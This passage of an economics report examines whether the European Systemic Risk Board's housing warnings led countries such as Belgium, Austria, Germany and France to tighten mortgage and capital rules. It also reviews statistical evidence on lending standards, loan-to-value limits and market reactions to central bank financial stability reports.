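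A researcher who looked only at mortgage limits and capital requirements would wrongly conclude that Dutch policy had not changed. Homeowners in the Netherlands can deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income, which encourages them to borrow. In 2018 the government announced that it would cut the maximum rate of this relief from 49.5% to around 37% by 2023. The earlier plan, which cut the rate by half a percentage point a year, would have left it at 47%. The ESRB considered even the new rate very generous compared with other countries, and it did not attribute the change to its warning.

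### Belgium's new rule

Belgium is the best example from 2016 of a government designing a policy after a warning. Since 2014 it had required banks that use their own models to add 5 percentage points to the risk weight of every Belgian mortgage. This protected the banks but did little to slow the growth of household debt. After the warning, the authorities designed a replacement that kept the 5 points and added a third of the bank's own risk weight, so riskier mortgages would need a larger increase in capital. The table shows the effect on a €200,000 mortgage, assuming a capital requirement of 10%.

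| Bank's own risk weight | Weight under the old rule | Weight under the new rule | Capital, old rule | Capital, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 18.3% | €3,000 | €3,660 |
| 30% | 35% | 44.9% | €7,000 | €8,980 |

Belgium needed a new rule even without the warning, because the old one expired in May 2017. The government had extended it for only one year in May 2016, as the ESRB (2016) recorded in a footnote to the warning. The warning is therefore more likely to have influenced the design of the new rule than the decision to have one.

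Even if the new rule was a response to the warning, it did not address the ESRB's main concern, which was household debt. Like the old rule, which had hardly affected the price of mortgages, it worked through bank capital instead of limiting loans directly. In 2018 more than a third of new Belgian mortgages exceeded 90% of the home's value, a larger share than before. In almost a fifth of new loans, repayments took more than half of the borrower's income. The ESRB concluded that Belgium still needed borrower-based measures.

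### Austria from 2016 to 2025

Austria had no macroprudential housing measures in 2016, but its Financial Market Stability Board was already discussing guidance on prudent lending that September. The board, which brings together the finance ministry, the central bank and the supervisor, also advised the ministry to create legal powers to limit mortgages. The ESRB knew about these plans and doubted that guidance would be enough.

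Austria created the powers in December 2017 but did not use them. In 2018 the authorities instead recommended that buyers pay at least 20% of the price themselves and that repayments take no more than 30% to 40% of income. The warning may have helped the new law pass, but the law was proposed before the warning.

Real house price growth in Austria fell from 8.8% in the second quarter of 2016 to 0.1% in the first quarter of 2017. Austria still had no measures in force then, so new rules cannot explain the fall. Lenders may have reacted directly to the warning, but that alone would not explain why growth had recovered to 4% by the third quarter of 2018, after the central bank and the supervisor had issued their guidance.

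In 2019 the ESRB judged Austria's policies sufficient, partly because mortgage lending and house prices were growing more slowly. In December 2021 it no longer judged them sufficient and issued a recommendation. Austria introduced binding limits on mortgage size (90% of the home's value), repayments (40% of income) and loan length (35 years) in June 2022. This was about six months after the recommendation and almost six years after the warning.

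The timing suggests that the recommendation mattered more, although house prices had also been rising faster in several countries by then. The binding LTV limit was looser than the 2018 guidance of a 20% down payment. The ESRB (2026) reported that Austria kept the same limits but made them non-binding from July 2025. A study of Austria would therefore have found new powers and guidance if it ended in 2019, but binding law if it ended in 2023.

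### Whether the risk fell

For its follow-up report, the ESRB recorded whether each weakness it had found in 2016 had grown, shrunk or stayed the same. Of the 31 ratings across the eight countries, 20 show no change, eight an improvement and three a deterioration. Half of the improvements were in Denmark. The ratings are coarse, since the ESRB counted Sweden's household debt as unchanged even though it had risen by 14 percentage points relative to income.

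Household debt fell substantially relative to income in only two countries, Denmark and the Netherlands, and neither is a clear success for the warnings. The ESRB put Denmark's fall at 18 percentage points in one passage and 16 in another. In 2016, Danish credit was already growing slowly and Dutch debt was already declining slightly. Households in both countries remained the most indebted in Europe.

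Six of the eight countries still had risks that policy had not addressed, for different reasons, and all six received recommendations in 2019. Finland and Luxembourg lacked the legal powers they needed. The Netherlands had the powers but set its limit too high, and Belgium relied on capital requirements. In Denmark, the ESRB thought that both the capital buffers and the limits on new mortgages might need tightening. Sweden had used many tools, and the ESRB blamed its remaining problems on tax relief for borrowers and the structure of its housing market, both of which a financial supervisor can do little about.

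The two exceptions were Austria and the United Kingdom. British household debt had risen since the warning. The ESRB was reassured mainly because British banks had enough capital to survive a stress test in which house prices fell by 33%. The British result is therefore a success in protecting lenders, but the record contains no evidence that borrowers had become safer.

### The countries warned in 2019 and 2021

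Germany received its warning in June 2019 and announced a package of capital buffers, including a 2% buffer on loans secured by homes, in January 2022. That was a long delay, even allowing for the pandemic. The announcement came within weeks of the ESRB adopting a recommendation to Germany in December 2021, and before the ESRB published that recommendation in February 2022.

This rules out publication as the cause but does not prove that the recommendation was, because a few weeks is very little time to design and agree on a set of capital buffers. German officials had probably prepared much of the package while the ESRB was preparing its recommendation, and Germany's central bank and supervisor both belong to the ESRB. The recommendation may have determined when Germany announced the package or how large it was. The ESRB and the German authorities may also have been responding to the same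 house prices.

France acted sooner after its warning, which the ESRB also adopted in June 2019. In December 2019, three months after the warning became public, France's High Council for Financial Stability recommended limits on mortgage repayments and loan length. This timing is consistent with the warning having worked, but the French authorities may already have been preparing limits. The council made the limits binding from January 2022, although the ESRB never sent France a housing recommendation, the stronger instrument that preceded the same step in Austria.

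The five countries that received warnings in December 2021 have been slower to show results. Hungary introduced a 1% buffer on property loans during the year to March 2026. Its central bank explained that homes had been overvalued since 2020 and that state-subsidised lending had made the problem worse. A warning to a government has limited effect if that government is subsidising the borrowing. Croatia Week's *Croatian Central Bank warns of rising interest rate and property market risks* (2026) reported that the central bank was still concerned about rapid growth in lending and house prices in July 2026. Croatia will raise its countercyclical buffer to 2% in January 2027, and Bulgaria will raise its buffer to 2.25% a few months later. Both increases will come more than five years after the warnings, which is too late to attribute them to the warnings.

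Some countries have loosened their rules. Germany halved its housing buffer to 1% in May 2025, and Belgium decided to end its own from July 2026 while raising its countercyclical buffer. Both gave lower housing risk as a reason. Iceland, which received a warning in 2019, now lets first-time buyers borrow up to 90% of a home's value instead of 85%. Authorities are supposed to relax some of these measures when risks recede, so loosening is not necessarily a failure. But a count of countries that tightened after a warning will include some whose measures no longer exist.

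### Countries that tightened without a warning

Estonia, Malta and Slovakia are the three countries that the ESRB studied closely in 2016 but did not warn. Slovakia's mortgage lending was growing at 13.8% a year, faster than in any of the eight countries that received one. By 2019 the ESRB considered policy sufficient in all three, compared with only two of the eight. Since the ESRB had selected countries partly on their policies, this doesn't mean that warnings do harm, but it does show that governments can build an adequate set of rules without a public warning. (Slovakia's rules did not protect it for long, as it received a warning in 2021.)

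Lithuania has never received a housing warning from the ESRB, but since February 2022 it has generally limited second and further mortgages to 70% of the home's value. This limit took effect a month after France's became binding and Germany announced its buffers. A Europe-wide rise in house prices, rather than ESRB warnings, could explain all three measures.

Countercyclical buffers have also spread well beyond the warned countries. Cyprus, Greece, Poland and Spain, none of which has received a housing warning, all announced increases between April 2025 and March 2026. By the end of that period, 25 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had a positive buffer in force or announced. Only 17 countries in the area have ever received a housing warning, so at least eight of the other 13 have introduced or announced a buffer without one. The increases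 in Greece, Poland and Spain reflect a newer approach, in which authorities build up the buffer in normal times instead of waiting for signs of danger. Seventeen countries now follow this approach. Any estimate of how housing warnings affected buffers needs to account for this general trend.

### How insiders judge the warnings

These dates fit poorly with the ESRB High-Level Group's view that the warnings triggered tightening in all 18 countries. The Dutch finance minister said the warning would lead to no additional measures, and the Netherlands' LTV limit then fell as the country had planned four years earlier. Luxembourg's first measure after the warning originated before the warning was issued.

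Its tally of eight countries with sufficient policies and ten without also depends on the date. The ten without sufficient policies are the eight countries that received recommendations, plus Bulgaria and Croatia. Austria is one of the ten, although the ESRB would have counted it as a success in 2019. By elimination, the eight successes include France, where the timing supports the view that the warning had an effect, but also Hungary, which found in 2025 that its housing market still needed new measures. The ESRB has described its method for deciding whether a country's policies are sufficient as largely qualitative and based on expert judgement.

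The group also cited high compliance with ESRB recommendations. Addressees complied fully in 61% of cases and largely in another 16%, while in 20% they took no action but gave an adequate explanation. These figures do not cover warnings, which require no such response. They also weight every addressee's grade equally, and recommendations had between 1 and 90 addressees, so one sent to dozens of authorities could affect the average far more than one sent to a single government about its mortgage market.

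The group's members had a stake in the answer. Its chair, Olli Rehn, was the ESRB's first vice-chair and the governor of Finland's central bank. The other members were the vice-president of the ECB and senior members of the ESRB's two advisory committees. They wrote the report for a legal review of whether the ESRB's mission or organisation should change, and they surveyed members of one of the ESRB's own committees. Dierick, an ESRB staff member, was similarly positive in an earlier article, *Residential and commercial real estate data markets and financial stability*, writing that the ESRB's warnings and recommendations had a very high compliance rate in practice. The article discusses the 2016 warnings as recent work and uses figures from that September, so it can't have drawn on much evidence of how governments responded to them.

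Insiders may still know of effects that don't appear in the public record. If a central bank used a warning to win an argument with a ministry, the record might contain only the resulting law. The High-Level Group said that the general warning of 2022 had helped policymakers to push through reforms, but admitted that its impact was difficult to quantify. It named no reform that would have failed without the warning, though even one such case would be stronger evidence than the count of 18.

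Finance ministers have the opposite incentive, because they would rather tell parliament that the government had already dealt with a problem than admit that an outside body had to point it out. Dutch and British ministers both replied this way, and would have had reason to even if the warning had worried them. Their claims to have acted already therefore deserve some of the same caution as the ESRB's praise for its own work, except where the dates support them, as they do for the Dutch loan-to-value limit.

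## Statistical comparisons across countries: warnings, recommendations and binding limits

Country records rarely show what would have happened without a warning. Comparing warned countries with unwarned ones might, but no published study appears to do this for ESRB warnings. Economists have instead estimated what lenders do when a country introduces mortgage limits, and what happens after a central bank's reports turn gloomier.

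The ESRB's own grades cannot provide the missing comparison, because the Board grades only countries that received recommendations. Its *Compliance report of Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2024), for example, assesses how Germany and Austria responded to the recommendations the Board adopted in December 2021.

### Why 18 warnings are too few

Suppose a researcher found 18 unwarned countries that closely resembled the 18 warned ones, and that unwarned countries have a 50% chance of tightening their rules within a few years. By convention, a difference between the groups is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant difference when there is a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The table shows the approximate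 power of this comparison, assuming each country decides independently.

| Chance that a warned country tightens | True effect of a warning | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 9% |
| 70% | 20 points | 23% |
| 80% | 30 points | 49% |
| 90% | 40 points | 79% |

The study would reliably detect an effect only if warnings raised the share of governments that tightened policy from 50% to about 90%. If a three-page warning led one more government in five to tighten, that would be a large effect, but the study would miss it about three times out of four. Detecting it reliably would take about 93 countries in each group, and the whole European Economic Area has 30.

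Even a statistically significant result could overstate the effect of warnings. If nine of the 18 unwarned countries tightened, at least 15 of the 18 warned countries would have to tighten for the difference to pass a standard test, a gap of 33 percentage points. If the true effect were 20 points, a significant result would therefore overestimate it by at least two thirds.

These figures are also too optimistic. Only 13 unwarned countries are available, not 18, and they had calmer markets or stronger policies. The 18 warnings also came in only three rounds, to countries that share many of the same swings in interest rates and house prices, so they provide less information than 18 independent cases would.

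### What lenders do when a country limits mortgages

Much better data exist on the next step, from a new policy to a change in lending. Every quarter the ECB asks senior loan officers at about 150 euro area banks whether their bank has tightened or eased its standards for approving mortgages over the past three months, and whether it did so "somewhat" or "considerably". Economists summarise the answers as a net percentage, the share of banks that tightened minus the share that eased. If six of a country's ten banks tightened, one eased and three changed nothing, the net percentage is 50. This measure doesn't reflect how much each bank changed its standards, so a bank that turned away a few more applicants counts as much as one that stopped lending to half its customers.

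Behn, Lo Duca and Perales (2026), in *How do macroprudential measures affect mortgage lending standards?*, related these answers to the borrower-based measures that 15 euro area countries introduced between 2009 and 2023. Their main regression has the form

Y = country effect + quarter effect + β × D + controls + error

where Y is the net percentage of banks tightening in one country and one quarter. D equals 1 in the quarter before a new limit takes effect, in the quarter itself and in the quarter after, and 0 at all other times. The country effect removes lasting differences, such as one country's banks usually being more cautious than another's. The quarter effect removes anything that hits every country at once, such as a rise in the ECB's interest rate. The controls cover credit, house prices, economic growth and the health of the banks, all measured one quarter earlier. The coefficient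 β is then the extra tightening around a new limit that none of these factors explains.

It was 23 to 25 percentage points, depending on the controls. This is a large change, since the net percentage averaged about 8 over the whole period. Behn and colleagues also estimated each quarter separately. The net percentage was 16 points higher than usual in the quarter before a limit took effect, 36 points higher in the quarter it took effect and 20 points higher in the next. Banks moved early because authorities generally announce limits in advance and a mortgage takes time to complete.

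Authorities impose limits when they see danger, and banks that see the same danger may tighten without being told to. The regression cannot rule this out entirely. But banks' own worries are unlikely to peak in the exact quarter a rule takes effect, so the timing suggests that the limits caused much of the tightening.

The effect also depended heavily on house prices. The extra tightening was about 40 points where prices had been rising unusually fast, and close to zero where they had been rising slowly or falling. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks lend more loosely in a boom, so the same limit then excludes more borrowers. The ESRB issues housing warnings mainly when prices and credit are growing fast, which is when a new limit seems to have the most effect. If a warning persuades a government to adopt a limit, there is good reason to expect lenders to respond.

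### Binding limits and recommended ones

Six of the 15 countries (Austria, Belgium, France, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia) introduced limits as recommendations that banks had no legal duty to follow. Behn and colleagues estimated the effects of binding and recommended limits separately, for credit standards and for the terms of approved loans. The last column of the table gives the probability of seeing a gap between the two estimates at least as large as the one observed if both kinds of limit had the same effect.

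| Extra net percentage of banks tightening | Binding limits | Recommended limits | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit standards | 30.8 | 16.4 | 0.11 |
| Overall loan terms | 13.3 | 9.5 | 0.71 |
| Loan-to-value ratios | 21.4 | 8.2 | 0.06 |
| Loan length | 7.1 | 7.0 | 0.97 |
| Other limits on loan size | 11.7 | 3.2 | 0.20 |

Binding limits had the larger estimate in every row. The gap was statistically significant only for loan-to-value ratios, and only at the 10% level, a looser standard that economists sometimes accept. The comparison relied on seven dates when countries introduced recommended limits and eleven when they introduced binding ones, so it could easily have missed even a substantial difference. The result is therefore weak evidence that legal force makes no difference.

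The net percentage of banks tightening their credit standards was 16 percentage points higher around recommended limits, about half the increase around binding ones. The result was significant at the 5% level and is some of the best statistical evidence that lenders respond to official advice they can legally ignore.

However, a supervisor advising its own banks is in a much stronger position than the ESRB is when warning a government. It examines those banks regularly, can often demand more capital from one whose lending worries it, and may seek a binding rule if they ignore the advice. It may also require banks to justify any departure, as Portugal did with the limits it introduced in 2018 (Koetter, Noth and Wöbbeking, *Illusive Compliance and Elusive Risk-shifting after Macroprudential Tightening*, 2025). The advice contains a number, and a bank can comply by changing its own guidelines.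 A government that receives an ESRB warning may need parliament to pass a law, and it answers to voters who want mortgages.

The same regression could test warnings directly if D marked the quarters around an ESRB warning instead of a new limit. Eight of the 18 warned countries were in the euro area when they were warned, about as many cases as there are for recommended limits. If the estimate were equally precise, with a standard error of about 6 points, the study could reliably detect an effect of about 17 points. It could detect the effect of a warning that influenced lenders as strongly as their own supervisor's advice, but would probably miss a weaker effect. It would not measure what governments did in response.

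The survey doesn't show whether banks met the recommended limits or only moved towards them. Authorities often allow exceptions, so even banks that comply fully can appear to fall short. When Slovakia recommended a loan-to-value limit of 90% in 2014, it allowed up to a quarter of new loans to exceed it. Portugal recommended that repayments take no more than 50% of a borrower's income but let banks exceed this for up to 20% of loans.

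Like Austria and France, Slovakia later moved from advice to law, adding a binding limit on debt relative to income in 2018. Competition is a plausible reason for such moves. A recommendation has the least effect on the bank most willing to take risks, which can then win customers that more careful banks turn away. A binding rule removes that advantage. Authorities can also use advice while they wait for legal powers, or to test whether a rule is necessary. Austria's later return to non-binding limits suggests that authorities do not always consider advice inferior to binding rules.

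### Whether gloomy reports restrain credit

Central banks also issue warnings in financial stability reports, which most of them publish once or twice a year. These reports are easier to study statistically than ESRB warnings because there are far more of them. In *Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications*, Londono, Claessens and Correa (2021) examined reports from 24 central banks between 2005 and 2019. They scored each report's tone by subtracting the number of positive words from the number of negative words and dividing by the total number of words, so a higher score means a gloomier report. They used a dictionary made for this purpose, since many words have different connotations in finance than in ordinary speech. A 10,000-word report with 400 negative words and 250 positive ones scores 1.5%.

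They then asked whether a gloomier report was followed by less borrowing a year later. Their main measure was the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far a country's ratio of private debt to national income is above or below its long-run trend. A large positive gap is a common sign of a credit boom. Across all 24 countries, the tone of reports was not significantly related to the gap.

The results differed by how countries organise financial stability policy. In some countries, the central bank sits on a committee with other authorities, such as the finance ministry and the supervisor. The table shows what followed a one-percentage-point rise in the gloominess score. Asterisks mark estimates that differ from zero at the 10% significance level or better.

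| One year after a gloomier report | Central bank not on a committee | Central bank on a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | +3.4 | −0.5 |
| Credit growth | +0.9* | −0.5 |
| Index of macroprudential tightening | −0.4* | +0.6* |
| Central bank's interest rate | 0.0 | −0.8* |

Londono and colleagues concluded that communication restrains credit more effectively when the central bank belongs to such a committee. Credit tended to rise after gloomy reports from central banks outside committees, but neither estimate for committee members can be distinguished from zero. The difference between the two groups is significant for both credit measures. These estimates do not show that members' reports reduce credit, although a version of the regression that accounted for policy changes did find a fall in credit growth of about 1.1 points.

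Some gloomy reports also describe a crisis that has already begun, rather than warn of one. In 17 of the 24 countries, the score peaked in 2008 or 2009, after the financial crisis had started. Credit often falls after a crisis, and central banks cut interest rates, regardless of what they wrote in their reports. The regressions include each country's growth, inflation and unemployment, but lack an equivalent of the quarter effects that Behn and colleagues used to remove shocks common to all countries.

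A one-point rise in gloom may not mean the same thing in both groups. Londono and colleagues found that when news coverage of financial risks became gloomier, gloom rose less in committee members' reports than in those of other central banks. Their explanation is that a central bank with access to policy tools can sound calm because it can act. If so, the two groups describe the same danger differently, and comparing what happens afterwards does not isolate the effect of the words. They also checked whether other features of a country, including its central bank's independence and transparency, could account for their result. The difference between the groups remained in most of these checks for the credit-to-GDP gap and for credit growth, but not for the burden of debt repayments.

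They also studied turning points, which they defined as peaks in the credit-to-GDP gap followed by at least a year of decline. For most central banks, a turning point within a year was more likely after a gloomier report, as one would expect if the banks had noticed real problems. The opposite was true for central banks on committees that control policy tools. But only Austria, Norway and the United Kingdom had such committees at the end of 2019, and they had 11 turning points between them over the whole period, which is too few to support a general rule about governance.

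The link to policy is more relevant to ESRB warnings. Countries tightened macroprudential policy after gloomier reports only where the central bank sat on a committee. The evidence is modest, as the estimate for those countries is significant only at the 10% level, but it makes sense that a warning has more effect when its author regularly meets the people who can act on it. The ESRB's national members have that access in some countries but not others, so the same warning could have quite different effects.

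### Reports and policy in central and eastern Europe

Word counts measure concern crudely, because a sentence about rising house prices can be reassuring in one context and alarming in another. *Central bank communication on financial stability*, by Martin, Nagy Mohácsi and colleagues, therefore used a language model to classify 27,100 sentences from the summaries of 319 financial stability reports. The reports came from the ECB, Austria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. The model sorted each sentence by topic, then scored it 1 if it expressed strong concern, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it described an improvement. Each report's index is the average of its sentence scores, and so lies between −1 and 1.

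The summaries expressed concern in good times as well as bad. On balance, the ECB's expressed concern throughout the two decades. Martin and colleagues attribute this partly to the reports' purpose of looking for risks and partly to central banks' failure to foresee the last crisis. That reaction is understandable, but readers learn little from serious concern when it appears in every edition.

Martin and colleagues also compared concern about household debt with the dates on which countries tightened or relaxed borrower-based measures. There were too few policy changes for a regression, so they relied on charts. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, limits clearly accompanied growing concern. When concern eased, the Czech authorities dropped their limits on debt and repayments relative to income, while Slovakia kept its own. The link was weaker in Romania and Slovenia. Austria introduced limits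 before concern in its central bank's reports rose sharply in 2023, and Hungary barely changed its limits after 2013 despite large swings in tone.

The countercyclical capital buffer followed the reports even less closely. Croatia, Hungary, Romania and Slovenia kept theirs at zero for years and then raised them, often when concern was declining. They may have wanted a reserve to release in the next crisis because they had none when the pandemic began.

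These comparisons have no control group, and the central banks that wrote the reports also set many of the policies. A close match may therefore mean only that a central bank explained a decision it had already planned. A poor match is also hard to interpret because, as Martin and colleagues point out, a successful warning may persuade banks and borrowers to be more careful and so make a binding rule unnecessary.

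Hungary before the financial crisis is a clearer case of failure. From 2004, its central bank expressed concern about households that earned forints but borrowed heavily in foreign currencies. If the forint fell, their repayments would rise without any matching rise in their wages. Neither the central bank nor the separate supervisor had the legal tools to restrict such loans, and in early 2008 they published a recommendation that drew attention to the risk. The crisis reached Hungary later that year, and it needed a rescue programme from the International Monetary Fund and the EU. The failure was partly one of timing, because the recommendation came too late to affect existing loans, but the concern expressed over the previous four years had not been enough either.

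The same reports include a warning that went unheeded abroad. Austrian banks owned many of the largest banks in the region. Before the crisis, most of the region's central banks voiced concern, but Austria's central bank was strongly positive about the banking sector's resilience. It became the most worried of the group only after the crisis began.

### How banks met tighter loan-to-value limits

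Even a binding limit can leave much of the risk in place. Koetter and colleagues studied more than a million mortgages that banks had made between 2009 and 2022 and later bundled into securities for investors. They looked at 11 occasions when the Netherlands, Ireland, Portugal or Belgium tightened its loan-to-value rules. They compared loans made in the four months before each change with loans made in the month it took effect and the four months after. They then subtracted the difference over the same months in countries that had not changed their rules, including Germany, France and Italy.

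Loan-to-value ratios fell by 11.5 percentage points in the month a tighter limit took effect, and by 4.4 points on average over the whole period after the change. Banks therefore appeared to comply, but only part of the fall came from smaller loans. The average loan shrank by about 6%, while the average home valuation rose by about 12%, which also lowered the ratio.

A higher valuation lowers a mortgage's loan-to-value ratio without reducing the debt. A €180,000 mortgage on a home valued at €200,000 has a ratio of 90%. If the valuer raises the home's value by 12%, to €224,000, the ratio falls to about 80%, but the borrower still owes €180,000 and the bank will recover no more if it has to sell the home. Koetter and colleagues suspect that some banks complied in this way, partly by replacing old mortgages with new ones based on more generous valuations. In the month a limit took effect, new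 loans were 7.5 percentage points more likely to replace an existing mortgage.

Their data do not prove it, because the data do not track the same homes over time. Valuations would also rise if buyers with small deposits dropped out and the remaining buyers chose more expensive homes. Some of the other changes reduced risk, since the new loans were smaller and 11 months shorter on average.

Koetter and colleagues also report that total lending rose after limits tightened, with about 15% more loans per region. This result depends on a jump in the number of loans in the month a limit took effect. In the following four months, the number was on average lower than in the four months before the change. Eight of the 11 changes took effect in January, including seven of the eight in the Netherlands, so the jump may partly reflect something else that happens to Dutch mortgages at the turn of the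 year. Most of the Dutch changes were the one-point annual cuts planned in advance. It is hard to see why such small, predictable cuts would cause a surge in lending or lower the average ratio by 11.5 points.

The extra loans went disproportionately to regions where homes take longer to sell. If a borrower there defaults, the bank may have to wait longer for its money or accept a lower price, and the loan-to-value ratio doesn't capture that risk. The authors call this risk-shifting, in which banks satisfy a limit on one kind of risk while taking on more of another.

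Koetter and colleagues cite studies that found similar side effects elsewhere. Tzur-Ilan found that loan-to-value limits in Israel reduced household debt but pushed many borrowers towards cheaper homes in poorer areas, farther from city centres. Han and colleagues found that a Canadian rule requiring larger deposits for homes priced at a million dollars or more failed to cool the boom and instead increased demand for homes just below that price.

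## Market prices and credit ratings after official warnings

Investors can respond to a warning much faster than governments or mortgage lenders can. It is easier to link an announcement to a price change within hours than to a mortgage limit introduced two years later. Economists have used these quick price changes to study how markets respond to central banks' reports and speeches, official lists of important banks, and stress tests. No published study appears to do the same for the ESRB's warnings.

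### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return that one would have expected without it. The researcher first estimates from ordinary days how the share moves with the market. Suppose a bank's share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market falls by 1% on the day of a warning. The share should then fall by 1.2%. If it falls by 2%, the difference is its abnormal return, the part that the market's movement does not explain:

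abnormal return = −2% − (1.2 × −1%) = −0.8%

A single abnormal return of −0.8% after a warning is weak evidence that the warning had an effect, because shares move every day for reasons nobody can identify. If the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points on ordinary days, it will be at least 0.8 points above or below zero on about 59% of them. An average of −0.8% across 100 unrelated warnings would be much stronger evidence, since chance alone would rarely move that average more than 0.3 points from zero.

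Researchers also need to know the moment investors learned the news. The news must surprise investors, because prices already reflect what they expect, and no other important news should arrive at the same time. Researchers can test their method on placebo days, when nothing was announced, to see how often it produces an apparent effect. They can also check whether prices fall after alarming announcements and rise after reassuring ones.

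Measuring market reactions over a short window helps to separate a warning's effect from its accuracy, because over several months a good forecast can look like a self-fulfilling one. *Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports* (Correa, Garud and colleagues, 2021) measured the tone of reports in 30 countries. According to Martin and colleagues' summary, a one-point rise in gloom preceded a 29-point increase in the probability of a banking crisis, a result that came mainly from the global financial crisis. The reports probably didn't cause those crises; the central banks had noticed real problems. *From dictionaries to AI* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 43 editions of the ECB's Financial Stability Review, whose tone darkened before financial stress.

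Event studies can understate the effect of a warning about systemic risk. A warning that makes investors fear for the whole economy might lower the market by 1% and a bank's shares by 1.2%. If the bank's shares usually fall that much when the market falls by 1%, their abnormal return is zero, even though the warning caused the entire fall. A researcher studying one country can reduce this problem by using a world share index as the benchmark, but this helps less when the warning covers the whole EU.

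### Reports and speeches by 37 central banks

In the largest study of this kind, Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (*Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability*, 2014) examined more than 1,000 financial stability reports, speeches and interviews from 37 central banks over 14 years. They concluded that optimistic reports raised share prices, possibly for a long time, and that pessimistic ones had no such effect.

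Born and colleagues' 2011 working paper, an earlier version of the article, covers 367 reports and 768 speeches or interviews by central bank governors between 1996 and September 2009. Software scored the overview of each report by counting optimistic and pessimistic words. Born and colleagues then called the top third of reports optimistic, the middle third neutral and the bottom third pessimistic. A "pessimistic" report was therefore gloomier than most others, but might not have contained a warning.

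They estimated expected returns by relating each country's index of financial shares to its own recent movements, a world index of such shares and a few other factors. They used only days at least 60 days away from any report or speech. The table shows the average abnormal return from the day of release onwards, in percent. Asterisks mark averages that differ from zero at the 10% significance level or better.

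| Trading days, including the day of release | Pessimistic reports | Neutral reports | Optimistic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.09 | +0.20* |
| 3 | −0.75 | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| 10 | −0.40 | −0.38 | +0.84* |
| 25 | −0.28 | +0.69 | +2.18* |
| 60 | +0.62 | +2.66* | +2.87* |

Optimistic reports preceded an abnormal gain of about 2.2% over five weeks, which is substantial for a document that most central banks publish twice a year. When Born and colleagues combined optimistic and pessimistic reports, counting a fall after a pessimistic report as a move in the expected direction, the average was 1.3% over the same period. An earlier draft, *Macroprudential policy and central bank communication* (2010), put the effect at 2% over a month, so the estimate depended noticeably on choices they made between drafts.

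### Did pessimistic reports really have no effect?

In the first three days, financial shares fell more on average after pessimistic reports than they rose after optimistic ones. They did worse than expected after 60% of the pessimistic reports, which is significantly more than half. The average fall of 0.75% was not statistically significant, probably because returns varied widely. Pessimistic reports tended to come out when markets were already volatile. The fall had disappeared by the twentieth day. Pessimistic reports may therefore have had a brief effect that could not be measured precisely.

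The neutral reports cast doubt on the longer-lasting effect of optimistic ones. After 60 days, shares had gained 2.7% following neutral reports, almost as much as following optimistic ones. Neutral wording is unlikely to have caused that gain. More likely, the model's estimate of normal share price growth was too low for reports of every kind. Many of the reports date from the mid-2000s, when financial shares were rising in much of the world, and the estimate may have been based on a different period.

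If so, neutral reports are a better benchmark than zero. After 25 days, returns were about 1.5 percentage points higher for optimistic reports than for neutral ones, and about 1 point lower for pessimistic ones. After 60 days, the differences were 0.2 and 2 points. Measured this way, the stronger response to optimistic reports shrinks at 25 days and reverses at 60. These differences may be partly due to chance, since each group contains only about 120 reports, but they make it unsafe to conclude that markets respond only to good news.

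There are also reasons to expect a real asymmetry. Since concern is routine in these reports, investors may treat only reassurance as news. High volatility before pessimistic reports suggests that prices may already reflect the bad news. Investors might also expect a worried central bank to support the market by cutting interest rates, but Born and colleagues found no systematic reaction in market interest rates to the reports, which counts against this explanation.

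They took the same finding as evidence that reports work by coordinating investors' views rather than by signalling future monetary policy. This fits the theory that a public signal gives everyone a common point of reference. But interest rates would also have stayed the same if investors had learned something about the banks or expected new bank rules, so the test cannot show that coordination was responsible.

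Surprise should matter in either case, so Born and colleagues tried to remove the part of each report's tone that could be predicted from the country's usual style, the quarter of publication and recent market movements. The combined effect over 25 days fell from 1.3% to 0.7% and was only just significant. Shares still gained 1.9% after optimistic surprises, but they also rose slightly, though not significantly, after pessimistic ones. If the reports' new content were driving the result, removing the predictable part should not have weakened it so much.

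The combined effect was only slightly larger where the central bank had a formal role in financial supervision (1.5%) than where it did not (1.2%). This is mildly encouraging for a body such as the ESRB, which has no power over banks, but even central banks without a supervisory role set interest rates and lend to banks in a crisis.

### Volatility, speeches and the financial crisis

A report can also help markets by reducing uncertainty. In 56% of cases, again significantly more than half, share prices fluctuated less in the 25 days after a report than in the 25 days before it. Born and colleagues concluded that reports reduce "noise" in the market. Over this 25-day window, volatility fell most after pessimistic reports, which had followed unusually volatile periods. Volatility tends to return to normal after such periods anyway, so the reports may not have caused all of the drop.

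Speeches did not reduce volatility, and their effect on prices differed before and during the financial crisis that began in 2007. The next table shows average abnormal returns, in percent, over 25 trading days for each period.

| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Reports before the crisis | −1.06 | +2.73* |
| Reports during the crisis | +0.65 | −0.32 |
| Speeches before the crisis | −0.10 | +0.84 |
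| Speeches during the crisis | +0.29 | +3.58* |

Before the crisis, reports moved prices but speeches did not. During the crisis, speeches moved prices and reports did not, though only reassuring speeches had a significant effect. In September 2007, for example, Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the ECB, said that Europe's major banks were sound. In a crisis, a scheduled report may be out of date by the time it appears, whereas a governor can respond to that day's events.

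Governors can choose when to give speeches, which also makes the effect of speeches harder to estimate. They spoke about financial stability mostly after share prices had fallen and become volatile, so some of the gains after optimistic speeches may have been ordinary recoveries, although the model was meant to account for recent trends. Isolated speeches moved share prices by about 1.3% in the expected direction over 25 days, while speeches within 60 days of another had no effect on returns and preceded higher volatility.

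More recent work also suggests that markets pay closer attention to officials in a crisis. In *Words That Move Markets*, Anastasiou, Bratis and colleagues (2026) found that the tone of ECB presidents and the cost of insuring euro area banks' debt against default were more closely linked in turbulent periods than in calm ones. Statements that were harder to read also accompanied signs of greater stress at banks. People who issue warnings hope to be heard before a crisis, when investors seem to pay officials the least attention.

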